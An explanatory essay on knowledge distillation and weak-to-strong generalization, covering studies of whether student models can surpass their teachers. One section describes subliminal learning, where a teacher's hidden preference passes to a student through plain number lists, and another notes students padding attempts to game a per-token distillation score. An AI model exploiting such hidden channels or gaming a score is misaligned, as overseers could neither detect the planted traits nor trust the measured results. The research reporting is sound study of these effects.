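Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education doesn't depend on any particular sense, as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Pretraining lacks this two-way communication, because the model can't ask a writer what a sentence meant. On-policy distillation comes closer, since the teacher responds to the student's own mistakes, but the student still can't decide what to ask.

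People also keep learning while they work, whereas a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed. Fixed parameters have the advantage that they can be copied. A company that has trained one good model can run thousands of copies the same day, while a school that has trained an excellent surgeon needs years to train the next.

### What a teacher gains by choosing the examples

The theory of machine teaching measures how much a well-chosen example helps a learner. The teaching dimension of a set of possible rules is the number of examples a teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out any one of them.

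Suppose that a chemical is clear below some temperature t and blue at t and above, where t is a whole number of degrees from 2 to 1,000. The learner knows that there is one threshold but not where it is. If t is 418, a teacher who knows t can show the learner that the chemical is clear at 417 degrees and blue at 418. These two examples leave only one possible threshold, so the teaching dimension is 2.

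| Who chooses the temperatures | Examples needed to find t |
|---|---|
| A teacher who knows t | 2 |
| The learner, by testing the middle of the remaining range | At most 10 |
| Nobody, since they are random numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 1,500 on average |

If the learner chooses its own tests, each one halves the number of possible thresholds, so ten tests are enough to find the right one among 999. With random examples, the learner can be certain only after seeing both 417 and 418. It takes 500 draws on average to see one of them and another 1,000 to see the other. An approximate answer takes far fewer examples, since 100 random ones leave only about 20 possible thresholds on average.

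Most training data for language models is closer to the random case, because the writers did not know what the model had yet to learn. This helps explain why models need so much more data than pupils do. Models could still end up knowing as much, because with enough random examples the learner finds the same threshold.

The two-example lesson also works only if the learner knows what kind of rule to expect. Otherwise, the learner could infer nothing about the other 998 temperatures from two observations. Human teachers can rely on much shared background knowledge like this, and they can check whether a pupil has it.

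The teacher in this example must already know t, whereas the learner can find it without a teacher by running ten tests. Well-chosen examples get a student to the teacher's level faster, but going beyond that level takes something like the learner's tests, where the answers come from testing the chemical.

### Traits that pass through random numbers

A student model can also acquire something its teacher never showed it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

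1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers in the right format.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

This can happen because many of a network's abilities depend on the same parameters. In a made-up model with two parameters, a and b, the liking for cats equals a and the number output equals 2a + b. Raising the teacher's a by 1 raises its liking for cats by 1 and its number output by 2. A student that starts with the parameters the teacher had before this change is then trained to raise its own number output by 2. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so a rises by 0.8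 and b by 0.4, since 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2. The student has therefore picked up 80% of the teacher's extra liking for cats, although none of its training examples mentioned cats. If the number output depended on b alone, the same training would have left a unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters, which fits this explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that a shared starting point is necessary because the links between a preference and a set of numbers are essentially accidental and differ between networks.

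*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that teacher and student do not strictly need a shared starting point. Students trained on numbers from biased teachers were compared with controls whose teachers had no bias. When teacher and student came from the same small language model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than the highest-scoring control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of only 0.8 points. A shared starting point therefore makes a large difference when the student sees only numbers.

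Coming from the same model as the teacher mattered much less in on-policy distillation, where Tang and colleagues found that it gave students no consistent advantage. In this method, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, including animal names that don't appear in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss in one version of the method, the transfer fell sharply.

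Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and that it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the parameters of a different, much smaller model. In some of their experiments, longer training on numbers strengthened the preference but made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

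Human teaching has no clear parallel to this. Pupils pick up accents and attitudes that nobody meant to teach them, but they do so from things they can see and hear. Copying out random numbers written by a cat lover would not make a pupil fonder of cats. We therefore can't assume that a student model has learned only what a person can find in its training data. It may share its teacher's faults in areas the data doesn't cover.

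### How pupils pass their teachers as a group

Human knowledge can grow even if most pupils never match their best teacher. Suppose a master boatbuilder has a skill of 100, and the skills of pupils who copy the master are normally distributed with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how skilled the best pupil will be, on average.

| Pupils in each generation | Average pupil | Best pupil |
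|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 98 |
| 10 | 90 | 105 |
| 100 | 90 | 115 |

If everyone in the next generation copies the best pupil, a village with ten pupils gains about 5 points per generation, while a village with three slowly loses the skill. Henrich used this kind of model to explain how small, isolated populations can lose complex skills.

The average pupil is always worse than the master. The village improves because its pupils differ, people can see at sea whose boats are fastest, and the next generation copies those builders. This is the same loop of selection and imitation that improved AlphaGo Zero, except that a generation takes decades. If nobody could tell a good boat from a bad one, the next generation would copy a pupil at random and lose 10 points on average.

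Turing similarly distinguished between individual minds, comparing them to atomic piles, in which one neutron can set off a growing chain reaction if the pile is large enough. He thought most minds produce less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a small proportion produce more, so one idea can lead to a whole theory. A society can manage with a small proportion of such minds because everyone else can copy their results.

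Developers can copy a model exactly. If one of a hundred models reaches 115, the next round can start with a hundred copies of it, all at 115, whereas an average human pupil of such a teacher would fall 10 points short. But identical copies share the same blind spots, and selection can't improve a group whose members all do the same thing. Developers therefore have to create variety, for example by sampling different attempts from the same model or giving each copy different problems.

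### Which inferences carry over

A coach can train a runner who is faster than the coach, and an editor can improve a novel that the editor could not have written. Similarly, a model can learn to do better work than its grader could produce, because the grader only has to recognize good work. But neither an editor nor a grader can reliably guide a learner toward qualities they fail to recognize.

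Students who surpass their professors are weaker evidence that imitation alone can take a learner beyond its teacher, because they have usually had other teachers, done their own experiments and worked on problems where the answer did not depend on the professor's opinion. A model trained only to copy a single teacher has none of these advantages. Its developers can add more sources, tools for running experiments, or a grader, but each addition makes the training less like pure imitation.

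The fact that some pupils stop at their teacher's level doesn't show that models will too. People have limited time, and they spend much of it relearning what earlier generations knew. A physicist may need more than twenty years of education before contributing anything new. Training a model to that level is also expensive, but its developer pays for it only once, and every copy can start with what the model has learned.

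## Do student models stay below the models that taught them?

Unlike a person, a model can learn from a single teacher, so researchers can compare student and teacher on the same test. Most students score lower than their teachers. Some slightly outscore a teacher of their own size, and others outscore their teachers with help from another source, such as correct labels or a grader.

### Students the same size as their teachers

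In the best-known exception, from 2018, Furlanello and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each student had the same design as its teacher but started from different random parameters. It learned from the teacher's probabilities, without the correct labels, and still made fewer errors than the teacher on new images.

| Parameters in each network | Teacher's error | Student's error |
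|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25% | 16.95% |
| 16 million | 17.69% | 16.69% |
| 22 million | 17.16% | 16.36% |
| 50 million | 16.87% | 16.00% |

On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, five of eight students beat their teachers. The other three had the most accurate teachers, but each classified at most 17 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly than its teacher did.

The averaging proof does not rule out these results, because it covers a perfect copy with unlimited data. These students saw their teachers' answers only for the training images, which the teachers classified almost perfectly. The soft targets therefore almost always indicated the correct label, and each student generalized to new images in its own way. With small language models, however, the teachers were far from perfect even on the training text, and the students improved only if they also trained on the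 actual next words.

Furlanello and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes, which destroyed any information about which classes resemble each other. All four CIFAR-100 students still beat their teachers, though by a smaller margin. Part of the benefit therefore comes from softer targets even when they carry no information about class similarity.

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, tested whether students outperform their teachers only because the teachers were poorly trained. With better training methods, they raised one teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 97.15%, and its student reached 97.40%. Second and third rounds of distillation added almost nothing. Pham and colleagues think distillation leads the student to "flatter" solutions, in which small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Such solutions tend to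 work better on new data. A model trained directly to find flat solutions, without a teacher, reached 97.42%. In this case, different training could have given the teacher the same advantage as its student.

A long line of students doesn't keep improving either. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Cho and Hariharan trained five generations of networks on CIFAR-10, each copying the one before. For two small designs, the last student did worse than a network trained in the ordinary way. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Ensembles of separately trained networks beat ensembles of successive generations in all four comparisons. For the smallest design, the error was 10.2% with separately trained networks and 12.8% with successive generations. Cho and Hariharan suspect that successive generations make similar mistakes, so averaging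 corrects fewer of them.

### A lead that more copying removes

Language models show what happens when a student gets much more of its teacher's output. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on their teachers' probabilities alone, then measured how well they predicted real text. They summarized the results in a formula for the student's loss, L_S:

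L_S = L_T + c × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens the student trained on. The factor c depends on how capable the teacher is relative to the student, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The second term measures how imperfectly the student imitates its teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, but it is always positive, so the formula never predicts that a student will do better than its teacher.

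In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, a student larger than its teacher could reach a lower loss than the teacher. But as they added data, up to 512 billion tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger network can represent everything the smaller one does, so with enough examples it learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes as well and loses its lead.

Ordinary training on real text has no such limit. Busbridge and colleagues found that it always overtakes distillation with enough data and computing power. Distillation is more efficient up to a certain point if the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

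Training a student on both real text and a teacher's predictions can help. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), a student learned from the real next token and from the probabilities given by a teacher of the same size (1.7 billion parameters) that had trained on the same amount of text. Compared with the same model trained without a teacher, the student was 1.0% better at predicting the kind of text it trained on and 3.5% better on other kinds. This resembles the result for image classifiers, and the real text provides a source of correction that a student would lack if it only copied its teacher. The student trained on only 50 billion tokens, so the experiment does not show whether the gain would last through much longer training.

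### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* by training Meta's open model LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The imitation seemed to work at first, as paid raters who didn't know which model wrote which answer judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

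Tests with known answers gave a different picture. The table shows accuracy on factual questions for the version of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA before imitation | 20% |
| After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 15% |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% |

The broad imitator had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the imitator did too 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA and 83% for ChatGPT when it answered the same question again. The imitator also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, and raters without expert knowledge often missed its errors.

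Style is easier to copy than facts because every answer is an example of it, while any particular fact may appear once or never. The imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of a base model's pretraining data. Gudibande and colleagues add that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations.

The third row of the table shows that copying can transfer ability, although the study is often cited as evidence that it does not. Training on relevant answers closed most of the gap with ChatGPT on factual questions. The approach that failed was trying to acquire all of a model's abilities from a small, general sample of its conversations.

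### DeepSeek-R1's students

Two years later, copying worked much better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also trained six smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning afterward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the scores below. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

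| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student with 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Student with 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 32-billion model trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

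All six students scored below R1 on every test, and the smaller ones generally fell further behind. Even so, the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model without long reasoning. Unlike most of the ChatGPT conversations, R1's samples showed the intermediate steps in solving difficult problems, and they covered the same subjects as the tests. The students were also built on better base models than LLaMA, so we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed.

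Majority voting reduced the gap between student and teacher. When the 70-billion-parameter student answered each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%, the same as R1 with majority voting. This is a single comparison on only 30 problems, but it suggests that the student could solve about as many of them as R1, though less reliably.

The last row of the table shows that a small model can gain more from a strong teacher than from practice alone. Averaged over these three tests and a fourth on mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter student with a teacher scored 71.55, and the model trained without one scored 58.45. The gap was smaller in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, which got 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 without, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective,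 but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### The two ceilings of on-policy distillation

R1's students learned by copying finished answers. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own attempts instead. *Solving Without Stopping* (September 2026) measured how much this method can improve a small model. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the students were smaller models from the same family. Each student took three mathematics tests before and after distillation, with 32 or 48 attempts per problem.

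| Student's parameters | Right in one attempt, before | Right at least once in all attempts, before | Right in one attempt, after | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Answering directly* | | | | |
| 4 billion | 43% | 74% | 55% | 60% |
| 1.7 billion | 29% | 65% | 44% | 60% |
| 0.6 billion | 5% | 51% | 33% | 60% |
| *Reasoning at length first* | | | | |
| 4 billion | 53% | 77% | 65% | 86% |
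| 1.7 billion | 36% | 66% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.6 billion | 24% | 59% | 29% | 86% |

Every student improved, but its accuracy in a single attempt stayed below both the teacher's accuracy and the share of problems the student could already solve at least once in many attempts before distillation. The second limit held in all 27 combinations of student, test and training method.

In this kind of distillation, the teacher can only score what the student writes. If the student never solves a problem, the teacher has no correct solution to score highly, so training mostly makes occasional successes more frequent. Problems that a student had never solved before distillation accounted for at most an eighth of its improvement.

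This ceiling is a pattern in the data, not a mathematical limit. On AIME 2026, the hardest of the three tests, distillation raised the share of problems that the largest student could solve at least once from 40% to 70%. The teacher's guidance through the early steps of a problem can evidently lead a student to solutions it would otherwise rarely or never have found. The two smaller students gained much less on problems of this kind.

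Another cause of the shortfall in long reasoning was that the smallest students often reached the right number and then kept writing until they hit the length limit. Early in training, the share of attempts that the 0.6-billion-parameter student finished within the limit fell from 58% to 11%. In a typical attempt that hit the limit, the teacher never gave the end-of-reasoning token a probability above about one in ten million, so the student got no useful guidance on where to stop.

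Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found a similar pattern with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The distilled students were clearly ahead of the original model when k was 64 or less, but the original nearly caught up at the highest values. This suggests that on-policy distillation mainly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to solve problems it could already solve.

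### Why a stronger teacher can teach worse

A better teacher often doesn't produce a better student. Cho and Hariharan trained the same small network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with three different teachers. The teachers' error rates were 30.2%, 26.7% and 23.9%, and their students' error rates were 30.6%, 30.8% and 31.0%, respectively. When trained without a teacher, the network had an error rate of 30.2%.

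The student was too small to imitate the larger teachers, and trying to do so interfered with learning the correct labels. When Cho and Hariharan stopped distillation partway through and finished training on the labels alone, all three students did better than the network trained without a teacher, though the student with the largest teacher still did worst of the three.

Busbridge and colleagues found the same "capacity gap" in language models. As the teacher improves, the student first improves and then gets worse, because the teacher's probabilities become harder to reproduce. The gap depends on how well each model can learn, which reflects its training as well as its size. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 4.3% on question-answering tests from a teacher of its own size that had trained on six times as much text. This was its largest gain. It gained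 only 2.8% from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had trained on the same amount of text as the smaller teacher.

On-policy distillation can fail when the teacher's scores don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student using four teachers in turn. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The most effective teacher was the same size as the student and had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

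To explain this, Wang and colleagues calculated how much more the teacher favored the student's right attempts than its wrong ones:

I = (average of log π_teacher − log π_student over right attempts) − (the same average over wrong attempts)

Here π is the probability that a model gives to each token the student wrote. Suppose the average is −0.5 per token for right attempts and −0.3 for wrong ones. Then I is −0.2, and training discourages right attempts more than wrong ones. This can happen when a strong teacher would solve the problem so differently that it assigns low probability even to the student's correct solutions. For the strongest teacher, the value of I stayed negative throughout training.

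The scoring can also reward a student for padding. A 100-token attempt with a total penalty of 50 averages 0.5 per token. Adding 900 tokens that carry no penalty lowers the average to 0.05 without correcting anything. In some runs, attempts grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed while the score kept rising. Limiting how much any single token could count prevented this.

A teacher can also score higher than its student and still have little to teach it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the student was the smallest of R1's six distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters. It gained little from the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which had learned from the same data in the same way. It gained much more from a version of that larger model that had learned something new through further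 reinforcement learning.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues showed in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (October 2026) that the training method causes part of many students' shortfall. When student and teacher initially favored different tokens, the student's attempts drifted during training into text on which the teacher's scores were a poor guide. Training on attempts the student had written beforehand worked better than the standard method in 14 of the 17 student-teacher pairs they compared. It raised one small student's score on four sets of competition problems from 9.0% to 39.8%, compared with 26.2% under the standard method and 47.5% for its teacher.

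In one pair of closely related models that already agreed on most tokens, the best method raised the student's score from 67.1% to 74.8%, slightly above the teacher's 74.4%. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with a ceiling at roughly the teacher's level, which a student can reach if the two models are similar enough, and occasionally exceed by a fraction of a point.

### What takes a student past its teacher

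The clearest way for a student model to surpass its teacher is to add information that doesn't depend on the teacher, such as correct labels. These labels helped the language models in the studies by Furlanello and colleagues and by Lu and Liu, and they can make even a weaker teacher useful.

Learning from several models can also help a student, for the same reasons as learning from several people, but the group still limits how well the student can do. Pham and colleagues describe an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which several students each learned from the same ensemble. Even averaged together, the students' predictions were no better than the original ensemble's and often worse.

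Further training with a grader can improve a student beyond what it copied. Li and colleagues studied JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by training R1's smallest student with reinforcement learning. It performed far better than that student and almost matched R1's 7-billion-parameter student, but remained well short of R1 itself.

Li and colleagues then distilled JustRL-1.5B from its own earlier version, the model from before reinforcement learning. This returned JustRL-1.5B almost exactly to its earlier level. Using the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher had the same effect, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The larger model had learned to reason from the same data as the earlier version, and JustRL-1.5B copied that way of reasoning without reaching the higher score. A student that has surpassed its teacher through practice can therefore lose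 its lead if it is trained to copy again.

### The dispute over Chinese laboratories

Companies may already be testing these limits on a large scale. In a joint advisory issued in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their models on the outputs of American ones since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say this involved billions of tokens from millions of exchanges. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development and say it made training much faster and cheaper.

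Some of the advisory's accusations are specific, such as the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The account of DeepSeek is harder to follow, because it lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models. Both teachers came out in the second half of 2025, months after the first release of R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

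The alleged volume is small for pretraining, which now uses trillions of tokens, but large for the training that follows. If the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek generated with R1 averaged 2,500 tokens, they came to 2 billion tokens, which greatly improved the reasoning of six models. Billions of well-chosen tokens could therefore improve a model considerably, but they could not replace a strong base model, as the attempts to imitate ChatGPT showed.

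NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. Scale alone cannot establish this, because it does not show what the companies' models could have done without the copied data. DeepSeek's researchers tested whether a model could learn to reason through practice by training a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The starting model was released in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it could not have copied that system's reasoning. After the training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. Practice can therefore produce some reasoning ability without a reasoning model as a teacher. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and the experiment does not show what R1 was trained on.

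A company would have trouble overtaking its source through copying, however efficient, because it can only copy a model that already exists. Suppose the leader's score rises by 2 points a month, copying takes four months, and the copy falls 5 points short of the original. When the copy is finished, the follower is 4 × 2 + 5 = 13 points behind the leader's newest model. Faster and more accurate copying would shrink this gap but could not put the follower ahead. To take the lead, the follower's own research would have to add more than 13 points.

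A follower could close some of the gap by copying several leaders. The agencies allege that the Chinese companies try to acquire the best abilities of each American model. A follower that succeeded might have the best model overall even if it led on no single task. It could also spend the money it saved on its own reinforcement learning. Distillation can thus help a follower overtake the leaders, but surpassing them on any single task would require improvement from another source.

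### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies fully isolates the effect of copying. R1's students, for example, started from base models that had already learned from human text, so they didn't learn only from R1. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train students at least as large as their teacher, starting from random parameters and using only that teacher's outputs, with no correct labels and no grader to select the outputs. They would then test both models on new problems with answers that a computer can check, first with one attempt per problem and then with 1,000.

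If the student were ahead after one attempt but the teacher caught up after many, the student would only have become more reliable. If the student regularly solved problems that the teacher failed in 1,000 attempts, it would have gained an ability the teacher lacked. The results of Busbridge and colleagues suggest that any lead would disappear with more of the teacher's output, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with ten or a hundred times as much. They could then add correct labels, a second teacher and a grader, one at a time, to see which produces a lasting lead.

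For the Chinese models, the equivalent would be to train the same base model twice, once with the disputed data and once without, which only the companies could do.

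## Can a weaker teacher train a stronger student?

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is usually the better model. People who train a system to outperform them are in the opposite position. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, imitated this situation by using small language models as stand-ins for people and much larger models as students. The title is their term for a student that outperforms the weaker teacher that labeled its training data. The experiment had four steps:

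1. Train a small model on the correct answers to half of the questions in a dataset. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher answer the other half. Its answers, many of them wrong, are the weak labels.
3. Train a large base model on the weak labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.

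The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of new questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 80%. The student has recovered (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or two thirds, of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only matched its teacher would have recovered none of it.

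### Good results on language, poor ones on ratings

The students almost always outperformed their teachers, but by how much depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on language, science, ethics and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size |
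| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students that learned from very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The poor result on predicting preferences matters most in practice, because companies use models that predict preferences to train chatbots.

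Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language questions by adding a confidence term to the loss. The student then trains toward a mixture of the teacher's label and its own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. At 0.75, if the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student's own answer is yes, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. The student can therefore keep an answer to which its teacher gives a low probability. This method raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but was slightly harmful when the two models were similar in size.

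In chess, training a series of models, each somewhat larger than its teacher, worked better than going straight from the smallest to the largest. For predicting preferences, training the student first on the conversations without the ratings helped. No method worked well on all three kinds of task.

### Why the student can avoid its teacher's mistakes

Burns and colleagues think the student already has most of the ability it needs. A large base model has learned a great deal about what makes an answer correct, so the labels only have to show it that it should give correct answers. On many tasks, giving their largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

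Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this idea for predicting numbers. Their main result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where each error is an average squared distance from the truth and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's. The student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to fit the teacher's labels.

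In this invented example, apples cost $2 per kilogram. The student knows that the price is proportional to weight but doesn't know the rate. Its teacher says that one kilogram costs $5 and that two kilograms also cost $5. The student's closest fit to these labels is $3 per kilogram.

| | 1 kg | 2 kg | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True price | $2 | $4 | 0 |
| Teacher's labels | $5 | $5 | 5 |
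| Student's answers | $3 | $6 | 2.5 |

The misfit is also 2.5, exactly the student's improvement. The proof uses the Pythagorean theorem. Training finds the answers closest to the teacher's among all those the student can represent. The lines from these answers to the teacher's labels and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

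The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth and has unlimited data. It also assumes that any average of two functions the student can learn is also one it can learn. This last assumption holds if training adjusts only a network's last layer, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network. The result holds approximately if data is limited or the student can only come close to the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classification, using the KL divergence to measure misfit.

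Later theory suggests that the improvement can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found conditions in which the error of a simple two-layer student network shrinks as the square of its teacher's. If the teacher's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to a hundredth. This matches a known limit on how much a student of this kind can improve. In other conditions, the improvement was smaller or absent. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed for similar models that a student can learn at the best possible rate even if more data would not improve its teacher. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the results show that such improvement is possible without predicting whether a chatbot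 would achieve it.

The student may also learn something from its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports average accuracy for 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The large students began at 75.1%. Their teachers, smaller models trained on correct answers, were more accurate, at 79.2%. After learning from them, the students reached 82.5%, compared with a ceiling of 86.3%.

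When the teacher got a question wrong and the ceiling model got it right, students were right 71.9% of the time. They could not have learned those correct answers from the teacher's answers to the same questions. When only the teacher was right, students were right 42.2% of the time. Some of this may be luck, since two training runs of the same model make different mistakes, but it suggests that students also learned from the teacher. Students gained most when their mistakes differed from their teacher's. But across 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, so they may have less to learn from each other.

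### Errors that the student learns

If the teacher in the apple example had said $3 and $6, the student would have fitted the labels perfectly and charged 50% too much, because a consistent error can look just like a rule. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) describes the favorable case, in which most wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled ones near them. When a teacher misjudges a whole category of questions, the wrongly labeled examples have no correctly labeled ones nearby.

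Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training would make the student imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Busbridge and colleagues saw the same thing in distillation, where students larger than their teachers lost their lead as the data grew. In the OpenAI experiments, large students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but the researchers could identify that moment only by checking the correct answers. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that too much training on weak labels can hurt the student, and that the student's results depend on the teacher's accuracy.

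Several newer methods aim to keep the student from training on wrong labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are right and trains the student only on those. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) takes into account whether the student already knows the answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each, usually giving the most to the best teacher without any information about their accuracy.

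### Training without a teacher's labels

If the student already knows the task, it may not need a teacher's labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had base models label their own training data. An algorithm searched for a set of labels that did not contradict each other and that let the model predict each label from the rest. The model then trained on these labels.

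| Task | Trained on correct or human labels | Trained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

On the last task, five people averaged only 60%, so the model had an ability that its human labelers lacked. But the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

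The most prominent concept may also be the wrong one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods that need less compute, as well as methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. In a test of judging whether politicians' statements were true, most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. None worked reliably across all the tests.

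In April 2026, AI agents made rapid progress on the original problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% on math and 47% on coding.

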